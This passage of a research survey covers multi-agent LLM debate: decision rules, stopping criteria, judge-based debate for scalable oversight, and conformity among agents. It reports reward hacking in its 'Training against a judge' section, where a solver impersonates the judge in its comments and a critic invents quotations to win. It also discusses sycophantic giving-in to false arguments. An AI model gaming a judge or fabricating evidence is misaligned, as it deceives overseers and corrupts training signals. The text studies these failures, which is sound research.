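| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
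| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

The voting averages leave out approval voting, in which agents can support as many answers as they like. Agents approved so many answers that 59% of the discussions using this method ended without a decision.

Voting's large lead on MuSR disappears with the larger model. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the smaller model had failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules. Voting keeps a clear lead only on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. In the 8B tests, voting did better on questions with an answer, while consensus was better at recognising when there was none. On four of the six benchmarks, a single 70B agent reasoning step by step beat both the voting average and the consensus average.

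Consensus's small lead on knowledge questions may be partly chance. With three agents, majority consensus and supermajority consensus (more than 66%) both require two agents to agree, so the two rules should be identical, but their scores with the 8B model differed by up to 3.5 points. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from that of discussion length, since voting debates averaged 3.38 rounds and consensus debates 1.42.

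In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as agents talked for more rounds before voting, though it jumped at the tenth round. Adding agents helped slightly, and limiting their contact early on helped more. Making every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Letting agents see only one another's solutions from the previous round, without discussion, raised it by 7.4 points compared with ordinary debate.

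*L-MAD* found a similar pattern in law. Its agents answered 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a statement followed from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall as the discussion went from one round to five, and to rise slightly as the group grew from two agents to five.

The better decision rule depended on the model. Consensus scored 88.5% and voting 84.8% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, but voting led 89.4% to 87.2% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that stronger models use the push for agreement to correct mistakes, while weaker ones give in too early. With Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, debate under either rule did worse than self-consistency.

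### Waiting for a stable answer

A majority can change from one round to the next. Before their discussion, most of the bridge agents favoured keeping the bridge open, but afterwards most favoured closing it, so a program that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes waiting to see whether an answer keeps its support. Its system, Aegean, can stop when at least α agents have given the same answer in each of the last β rounds. With α = 3 and β = 2, the bridge agents would need one more round to confirm the majority for closing.

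On grade-school mathematics with three models, accuracy was 85% when discussion ended after one stable round (β = 1) and about 98% after two (β = 2). Waiting for three or four stable rounds took longer without improving accuracy. On olympiad problems with five models, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or five agents had to agree, so requiring unanimity only added delay.

The main practical benefit is speed. In ordinary debate, every agent waits for the slowest one. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Aegean can cancel the remaining work once enough agents agree. With GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the average time on grade-school problems from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds. Across four benchmarks, its accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the accuracy of debate with a fixed limit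 on rounds.

Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of Aegean's answers never falls from one output to the next. The proof assumes that an agent who reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Under this assumption, subversion never happens, and any agent who reads a right answer will be right in the next round. Agent 5 breaks this assumption in the bridge example.

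The assumption also fails in the researchers' own test. Llama 3.1 8B read solutions to AIME problems from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that was right 70% of the time. Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, but the assumption requires at least 70%.

Waiting for stability can do harm if agents can be talked out of right answers. In one of *L-MAD*'s examples, all three agents correctly accepted a statement about who pays the upkeep of pledged property. In the second round, one agent objected that the statement mentioned an exception that was not in the article, and the other two agreed. Stopping at the first unanimous answer would have returned the right one, but waiting for two stable rounds would not. In another example, all three agents misread an article from the start and never changed their minds, so both rules would have returned the wrong answer.

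### When to overrule the majority

A split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. With the mid-sized models in *L-MAD*, unanimous answers were right about 70% of the time, compared with 48% for split answers. A city could therefore send split decisions to an engineer.

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the decision of when to side with a lone dissenting agent. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds. They ended with a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Always siding with the lone agent would sharply lower accuracy, but a program that sided with it only when it was right would raise overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

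Their program uses a set of decision trees trained on 22 features of each debate. Some record behaviour, such as whether the minority kept its position and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. Eight come from GPT-4o's assessment of the arguments, including how many agents changed sides without giving a real reason. The program overruled the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided directly, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

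The gain may be somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues set the program's level of caution separately for each benchmark, using the same predictions they then used to measure its success. With one setting for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points. The program also needs to learn from past disagreements with known answers, which a city is unlikely to have for decisions like closing a bridge.

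### What a guaranteed ending guarantees

Prakash proves that every DCI session ends. Each session has at most R rounds, and agents can open smaller sessions on parts of the problem down to a fixed depth D. If there are at most B(d) sessions at depth d, the total number of rounds is at most

R × (B(0) + B(1) + … + B(D))

The number of options is also limited, and the final tie-breaker always picks exactly one. The agents can't argue forever, and the city always gets a decision with a record of the objections. This is valuable when delay is dangerous, as it may be with a damaged bridge.

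The proof guarantees that a session will finish on time, but not that its decision will be right. A program that always chose the first option after two rounds would also finish on time. Sessions can also end without agreement, and 51% of DCI's sessions needed the forced tie-breakers. Prakash warns that the formal structure may give people too much confidence in a wrong answer, and that they may overlook a note that the decision was forced.

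Rules that require agreement can't guarantee on their own that a discussion will end. Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean can always produce an answer after two rounds of revision, but three agents who hold three different answers could continue indefinitely without reaching a quorum of two. Aegean's default settings limit discussion to five rounds.

A right to reopen the decision is only a partial remedy. Kaesberg and colleagues let agents challenge a finished answer and propose a replacement, in one version with extra passages from Wikipedia. The replacements brought no overall improvement, and on reasoning tasks they made about 3% of the challenged answers worse. DCI's closing record is more demanding because it lists in advance what would justify reopening the decision. For the bridge, that is a new measurement below 30%, which the city still has to obtain.

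## The case for a separate judge

Fixed rules can require agent 3 to defend its remark about a measurement error, but the five agents still decide among themselves whether the defence is good enough. If they all accept weak excuses, rules about turns and replies won't help. Some researchers would therefore give the decision to a separate judge. The debaters would compete to persuade that judge instead of trying to agree.

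### A contest in front of a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei designed such a contest at OpenAI and described it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The rules don't force either agent to lie, and both may give the same answer.

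Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both acted honestly. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the agents could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. An agent that wins by exposing its opponent's mistakes has no reason to ignore them, whereas under a consensus rule agent 5 loses nothing by agreeing with the majority.

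Irving and colleagues also had a different purpose from most work on debate among agents. Du and colleagues, for example, had agents debate to get a better answer to the question at hand, while Irving and colleagues wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The judge's verdicts serve as rewards during training, in the hope that agents learn to give honest answers because those are the easiest to defend. A trained agent can then answer without a debate.

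The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a debater says how many prime numbers there are up to a million and must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. After about twenty halvings, the dispute has narrowed to a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime, though it could never have counted all the primes itself.

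Irving and colleagues put this more generally. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q, with H = 1 if the judge accepts the first debater's case. A judge who sees only one debater's statement x can be won over whenever

∃x H(q, x) = 1

that is, whenever some statement persuades the judge. With an opponent who replies y, the first debater can be sure of winning only if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

so its statement has to survive every possible reply. Longer debates add more layers. With perfect play, a judge of limited computing power could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a proposed answer is limited to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

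The one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

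### When a lie can win

The prime-number example works because the judge can check the last step perfectly. Irving and colleagues list several reasons real judges may do worse. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They may not understand the concepts in dispute, or may lose track of a long exchange even if they could follow each step. A good answer may also depend on weighing a lot of weak evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument at a time.

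The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent can't refute. Even against an equal, an honest debater may struggle if the liar hides a flaw in a long, complicated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses this problem in theory but doesn't show how often real judges would be fooled.

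Early experiments with language models limited judges in a different way. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued about a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped, and human judges did better than model judges, but some of the benefit may have come from debaters passing on facts from the story. When Kenton and other researchers tested debate in 2024 without hiding information, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly.

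### Human and model judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared 507 human judgments with more than 75,000 from models. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, one assigned to defend a true statement and the other a false one. One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

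Among 92 people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, also Claude Opus 4.5, which defended one of the two statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The corrections are good evidence that opposed advocates can change people's minds in the right direction. The final accuracy is less impressive, because guessing would give 50% and, with groups this small, the nine-point lead over people who had questioned one adviser could be chance. In a further test, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a related subject. Their 58.4% accuracy wasn't significantly better than guessing.

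Testing models was harder because they could already answer most of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the prompt gave half the judges a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with assigned beliefs | After, with assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
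| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

Only three of these ten changes were statistically significant, and all three were gains. GPT-5.2 improved without an assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with one. Three small open models did worse after the debate when they had no assigned belief. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about what guessing would give.

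The paper's title is too sweeping, since debate did correct some model judges. Without assigned beliefs, all five models in the table were also far more accurate than the people, before and after the debate. The results with assigned beliefs are hard to interpret because the prompt told models to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been unpersuaded, or may just have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

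### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Both voting methods improved significantly after the debate, but the weighted vote was then right in only two more groups than the plain vote.

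Carro and colleagues formed these hypothetical groups afterwards by combining answers that people in several of their experiments had given before any discussion. Human judges benefited from the advocates' debate, but not from discussing it with each other. When people in one of the experiments talked the debate over in small groups, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, although they became more confident.

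No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges from start to finish. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, accuracy under a weighted vote rose from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be chance. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the judges' discussion. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had been given the true belief. These panels started the discussion with the right majority 92.6% of the time and ended it with the right answer 81.9% of the time.

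Carro and colleagues then looked at judges who were in the minority after the debate. The table shows how often they changed sides when the panel discussed the question without having to agree. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges on mixed panels came from five models, and each had a persona with traits such as religion and political affiliation.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
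|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Mixed, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give in than one with the wrong answer. The pattern was reversed in mixed panels, though the difference between uniform and mixed panels was significant only with seven judges. If lying were always harder than refuting a lie, judges with the right answer should have held out more often in both kinds of panel. But unlike Irving's debaters, the judges weren't competing to win, and the models may have stuck more firmly to the false beliefs in their prompts.

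Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant gain. But these judges had scored 61.3% before reading the debate, so the debate and discussion together added only three points. The benefit could come from the different models, the personas or both. Carro and colleagues didn't test a vote among mixed judges, which may be the most promising design.

### Training against a judge

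Irving's proposal was about training, where the debaters get many chances to learn what a judge will accept. A model trained on a judge's scores may discover that fooling the judge is easier than doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the scores.)

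A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge was frozen during training, so it couldn't adapt to new tricks. In the baseline, a solver wrote a solution and the judge scored it. In debate, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. The solver's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

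Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

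(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small gain, but staying near the peak matters more. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when accuracy had started to fall and training should stop.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured, and soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues got their results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting back its reasoning, the critic routinely invented quotations and the judge often accepted them.

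Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, which used Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier mathematics problems. The solver also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and suggest that Wells and colleagues therefore handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. In both experiments, solutions improved even while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

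For training, this may be acceptable. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic, so the critic's lies never reach a user. But Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a small number of mistaken judgments can cause a large error in what a model learns, and that an adversarial debate isn't always the best way to use a judge.

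### Appointing a judge from the group

When a group of agents uses a judge to decide whether to close a bridge, the city acts directly on the verdict, so a critic that wins with an invented quotation does harm. Good results from debate training are therefore only weak support for letting a model judge settle a group's decisions.

The judge's ability relative to the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with a weaker model judging a stronger one's answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the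 critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and also reports that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

If five copies of one model appoint a sixth as judge, none of them is likely to be better than the judge at spotting mistakes. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 study by Kenton and others, debate could even lower accuracy when the judge and debaters were the same model. ARGORA's outside judgment has a similar weakness, since it comes from the model that scored the arguments. A related model can still be a useful judge if its ability differs enough from that of the model it judges. One of the largest gains that Elasky and colleagues found, 15.7 points, came from Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, which solved about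 twice as many of the problems as Opus 4.5 did.

An agent can also have an advantage because it has read something the judge hasn't. Agent 4 has read the table and reports 38%, while agent 3 suspects an error. The judge can resolve this disagreement by looking up the row, where it will find the 38%, but not by only noting what each agent says. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, judges checked the answers far less often once a critic had spoken.

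The group could instead appoint several judges, but copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Someone could also pack the panel or pressure it to agree, the two threats to human courts that Dewan describes in *When Consensus Acquits*. On the present evidence, a cautious city would choose judges that run on different models from the debaters, give them the inspection report as well as the arguments, and collect their votes before they talk to one another. It could also keep the debate short, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

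## Whether agents change their minds because of the arguments

Letting agents revise their answers after reading one another's messages improves accuracy only if corrections (wrong answers becoming right) outnumber subversions (right answers becoming wrong). Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right before a debate. The debate corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers and subverts 12 of the 60 right ones, leaving 58 right. Accuracy falls even though wrong answers were more likely to be corrected (25%) than right ones were to be subverted (20%).

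In the notation used earlier, p is the share of answers that start out right, and c and s are the correction and subversion rates. Debate breaks even when (1 − p)c equals ps, or

c / s = p / (1 − p)

With 60% right at the start, the correction rate must be 1.5 times the subversion rate, and here it is only 1.25 times. Solving the same equation for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p* = c / (c + s)

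In the example, p* is 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. With these rates, debate raises a group's accuracy if it starts below 56% and lowers it if it starts above. If the rates stayed the same from round to round, accuracy would keep moving towards 56%.

*The Cost of Consensus* reports both rates for groups of ten identical agents that debated for three rounds. GSM-Hard contains grade-school math problems with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions from difficult MMLU subjects. The last two columns compare the group's vote after debate with its vote after each agent revised its answer alone.

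| Model and benchmark | Correction rate | Subversion rate | Break-even accuracy | Vote after debate | Vote after revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 18.8% | 6.9% | 73% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 18.9% | 12.9% | 59% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 8.0% | 10.9% | 42% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 15.8% | 21.4% | 42% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
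| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.7% | 70.0% | 13% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 17.7% | 14.8% | 54% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Qwen's debate rates on GSM-Hard would raise the accuracy of any group that started below 73%, but agents that revised alone did slightly better. Agents can correct their own mistakes, so a correction made during a debate may not be due to the other agents.

### Separating persuasion from conformity

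In the bridge example, agent 5 moved from "close" to "keep open" after reading the other agents' messages. To find out why, an experimenter could rerun its second answer under four conditions:

- Agent 5 sees only its own first answer and a request to reconsider.
- It also sees that three of the other four agents answered "keep open".
- It sees their reasons as well.
- It sees an equally long text about something else.

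If agent 5 changes its answer in the first condition, when it is alone, the others may have had no influence. If it keeps its answer when alone but changes it after seeing the others' answers, it is conforming. If it changes its answer only after seeing their reasons, the reasons may have persuaded it, provided that the irrelevant text doesn't have the same effect.

Conformity can be sensible, because the answers of agents that are usually right are evidence. Persuasion can also do harm if the argument is bad. An experiment therefore has to record both what prompted each change and whether it was a correction (wrong to right) or a subversion (right to wrong).

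Hao, Wu and colleagues used the first three conditions in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026). Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers took 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed and had every agent answer again under each condition, which gave 5,200 cases.

| What it took for the agent to change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
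|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to reconsider | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' answers and reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The largest group changed their answers without seeing any messages. Comparing only the answers before and after debate would have made these changes look like effects of the discussion. Of the agents that kept their answers when alone, 29.3% adopted another agent's answer without seeing any reasons for it. Only 487 first changed their answers after seeing reasons, and these changes included slightly more subversions than corrections. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that persuasion was more reliable than conformity.

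Agents still switched to right answers more readily than to wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compared agents that had similar numbers of others agreeing with them. When the agents saw only answers, 33% of the wrong agents adopted an available right answer, while 24% of the right agents adopted a wrong one. When they also saw reasons, these figures rose to 40% and 32%. Reasons increased switching in both directions by about the same amount, so they didn't help agents tell right answers from wrong ones.

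The number of agents on each side had a much larger effect. An agent that was the only one with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 68% of cases after seeing the others' answers, and in 96% after also seeing their reasons. In a separate test, 250 agents that had started out wrong saw four prepared answers without reasons. Their accuracy was 6% when none of the four was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were.

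Debate improved individual answers. On the disputed questions, agents were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the other agents' reasons. But the majority vote on all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time after either kind of revision. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate corrected 107 majority answers but introduced errors in 107 others, and it used 57% more tokens.

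The request to reconsider is an imperfect control, because its effect depends on the wording. On GPQA, asking GPT-4o to "reconsider" changed 16.7% of its answers, but asking it to answer again changed only 8.8%. An agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on a second try, so some of the 960 apparent cases of conformity may be random variation.

### Evidence for conformity

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After two rounds of debate, the majority vote was less accurate than before in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of the losses were small enough to be due to chance, but the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on MMLU. Overall, agents switched from right answers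 to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Conformity could explain this, but so could agents reasonably treating the others' answers as evidence. Wynn and colleagues did not test agents that answered again without debating, so their results show that debate can do harm, but not how much of the change came from the other agents.

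*The Cost of Consensus* tested agents that read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen agents scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard after reading it, compared with 58.8% after reading one another's work on the actual problem. The unrelated solutions may have helped by showing useful arithmetic steps, but relevant ones should have helped at least as much.

In the study, Qwen agents adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. This figure must either include agents that already held that answer or cover only those that disagreed with it, since agents abandoned only 12.9% of their right answers, too few for 85.5% of all agents to have switched. A comparison with isolated revision gives clearer evidence of conformity. After debate, an average of 90.1% of agents agreed on an answer, up from 81.7% when they revised alone, but the vote was six points less accurate.

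Researchers often call this behaviour sycophancy, a term they first used for models that agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B or both. They looked at questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. Two Llama agents failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of these cases on common-sense questions, while three Qwen agents failed in 32% on MMLU-Pro. These failures include debates that ended without agreement, so not all of them are cases of conformity.

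Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini score each agent's sycophancy, meaning how far it echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Across the common-sense debates, this score was closely correlated with how often agents abandoned right answers (r = 0.90). But the scoring instructions counted changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. The two measures therefore overlap, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks that sycophancy causes agents to abandon right answers.

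### Where the tendency comes from

Models' tendency to give in to false claims seems to come from pretraining, and later training may even reduce it. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) compared four families of models before and after training on human feedback. The earlier versions, which had only learned to predict text, gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. This is evidence against a common explanation, that training on human feedback makes models too agreeable. Du and colleagues suspected this in 2023, and *The Cost of Consensus* repeats it.

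Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly on its own. Before answering, the model read messages from three other models, all arguing for the same wrong answer. It then answered incorrectly 75.8% of the time. When the messages contained deliberately weak arguments, the figure fell to 30.3%, so the quality of the arguments mattered.

A closing line saying that all three perspectives agreed had an even larger effect. With the other models' names removed, strong arguments misled Llama on 35.8% of questions without this line and 81.0% with it, although the line contained no new argument. When the researchers presented the messages as Llama's own earlier replies, strong arguments misled it on 97.8% of questions and weak ones on 93.0%.

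To locate the effect inside the model, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question with and without the false messages. They then copied the model's internal state from the clean run into the run with the false messages, one layer at a time. Copying it at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, but from layer 18 onwards it restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The false messages therefore take effect between layers 14 and 18 of the model's 32.

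These experiments give the model little chance to resist. In the main version, the prompt ends just before the answer letter, so Llama has to answer without first working through the arguments. The results are good evidence about a small model's first reaction, but a reasoning model with time to check the messages might respond differently.

### Opinions that barely move

An agent's stated agreement may not reflect the answer it would give in private. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney) compared agents' answers in private before and after discussions between simulated cultures, and found that perceived peer pressure could change those private answers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found almost the opposite with newer models, whose stated agreement changed easily while their answers stayed the same.

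Qian had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three GPT-5.6 models. Each agent first answered alone, then took turns replying to one other agent at a time. For each reply, it was told to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone.

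Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions, depending on the group, and in 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. Yet 92% to 97% of their final choices matched their initial ones.

The arguments had some effect that the choices don't show. Qian had Qwen and Inkling rate their own earlier statements from 1 to 7 after reading either another agent's message or neutral filler of similar length. When both sides were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the message, but Qwen usually kept its answer. Inkling's rating hardly changed.

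One explanation for the stability is that the agents had little to disagree about. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. Qian therefore privately told some agents to oppose the message they were answering. Agents who faced this opposition changed their choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. However, they could see their opponent's original answer, which may have made the opponent's new position less convincing.

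GPT-5.6 agents that strongly agreed with an objection to their own view changed their choice every time, though there were fewer than forty such cases. In one, another agent had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question. Qian suggests that agents rarely raise useful points the others haven't considered because they all start from the same prompt and similar knowledge.

### Reconciling the results

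Newer models may be better at resisting bad arguments. Hao and colleagues gave three models the same 500 test cases, drawn from 100 questions. In each case, one other agent sent a message supporting a wrong answer. The message contained the answer alone, an assertion that it was correct, empty text that resembled reasoning, or a plausible false argument. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

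| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

DeepSeek seems to have detected when an argument was empty, while GPT-4o gave in to empty arguments more often than to bare assertions. But all three models gave in most often to the plausible false argument, so a model can respond to an argument's content without recognising whether the argument is good. The comparison also exaggerates GPT-4o's tendency to give in, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which it had already shown signs of doing so.

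The type of question also affects whether debate corrects a majority or misleads it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) followed majorities through debates among open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. On finance questions, a wrong initial majority became right in 12.8% of debates, while a right one became wrong in 2.0%. On a benchmark of ethical judgments, majorities changed about as often, but wrong ones became right in only 3.3% of debates and right ones became wrong in 12.3%. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5% on the ethics questions but rose on the other five benchmarks in the comparison.

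These agents often followed the majority on questions of value, unlike Qian's, which held firm. Differences between the models may explain this, but so could the number of opponents. Qian's agents answered one opponent at a time, whereas an agent in an ordinary debate may face several at once. In Hao's experiment, agents with the right answer rarely gave it up when three of the four other agents agreed with them.

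Whether an agent can see its own earlier answer also matters. In Qian's study, Qwen gave its chosen option an average probability of 46% when it saw only the question, but 93% once its own answer was part of the discussion. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, Llama read the false messages before it had given any answer, and it gave in far more often when they looked like its own replies than when they came in a user's message. Both results fit a tendency to stay consistent with what the model appears to have said already. However, Llama gave in at least as often when the messages looked like the output of a software tool, so consistency can't be the whole explanation. Such a tendency could help an agent resist a misleading majority when its answer is right, but it would make the agent just as resistant to good arguments when its answer is wrong.

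### Remedies

Telling agents to care about the truth has not worked well. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. Subversions didn't fall significantly, and in many cases became more common. Kumarappan and Mujoo's best warning prompt reduced subversions by 65 percentage points in the situation it was written for, but by only 14 to 28 points in others.

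Making agents more stubborn also makes them less likely to correct their mistakes. Hao and colleagues trained a program to predict which agents would adopt another's answer, then told the 20% most likely to do so to think independently. Among these agents, subversions fell by 1.4 percentage points but corrections fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not change significantly. When the researchers used the answer key to select agents that had the right answer but were likely to abandon it, telling them to think independently raised accuracy by 14.6 points. The prompt can therefore help, but choosing which agents should receive it requires knowing which ones are right.

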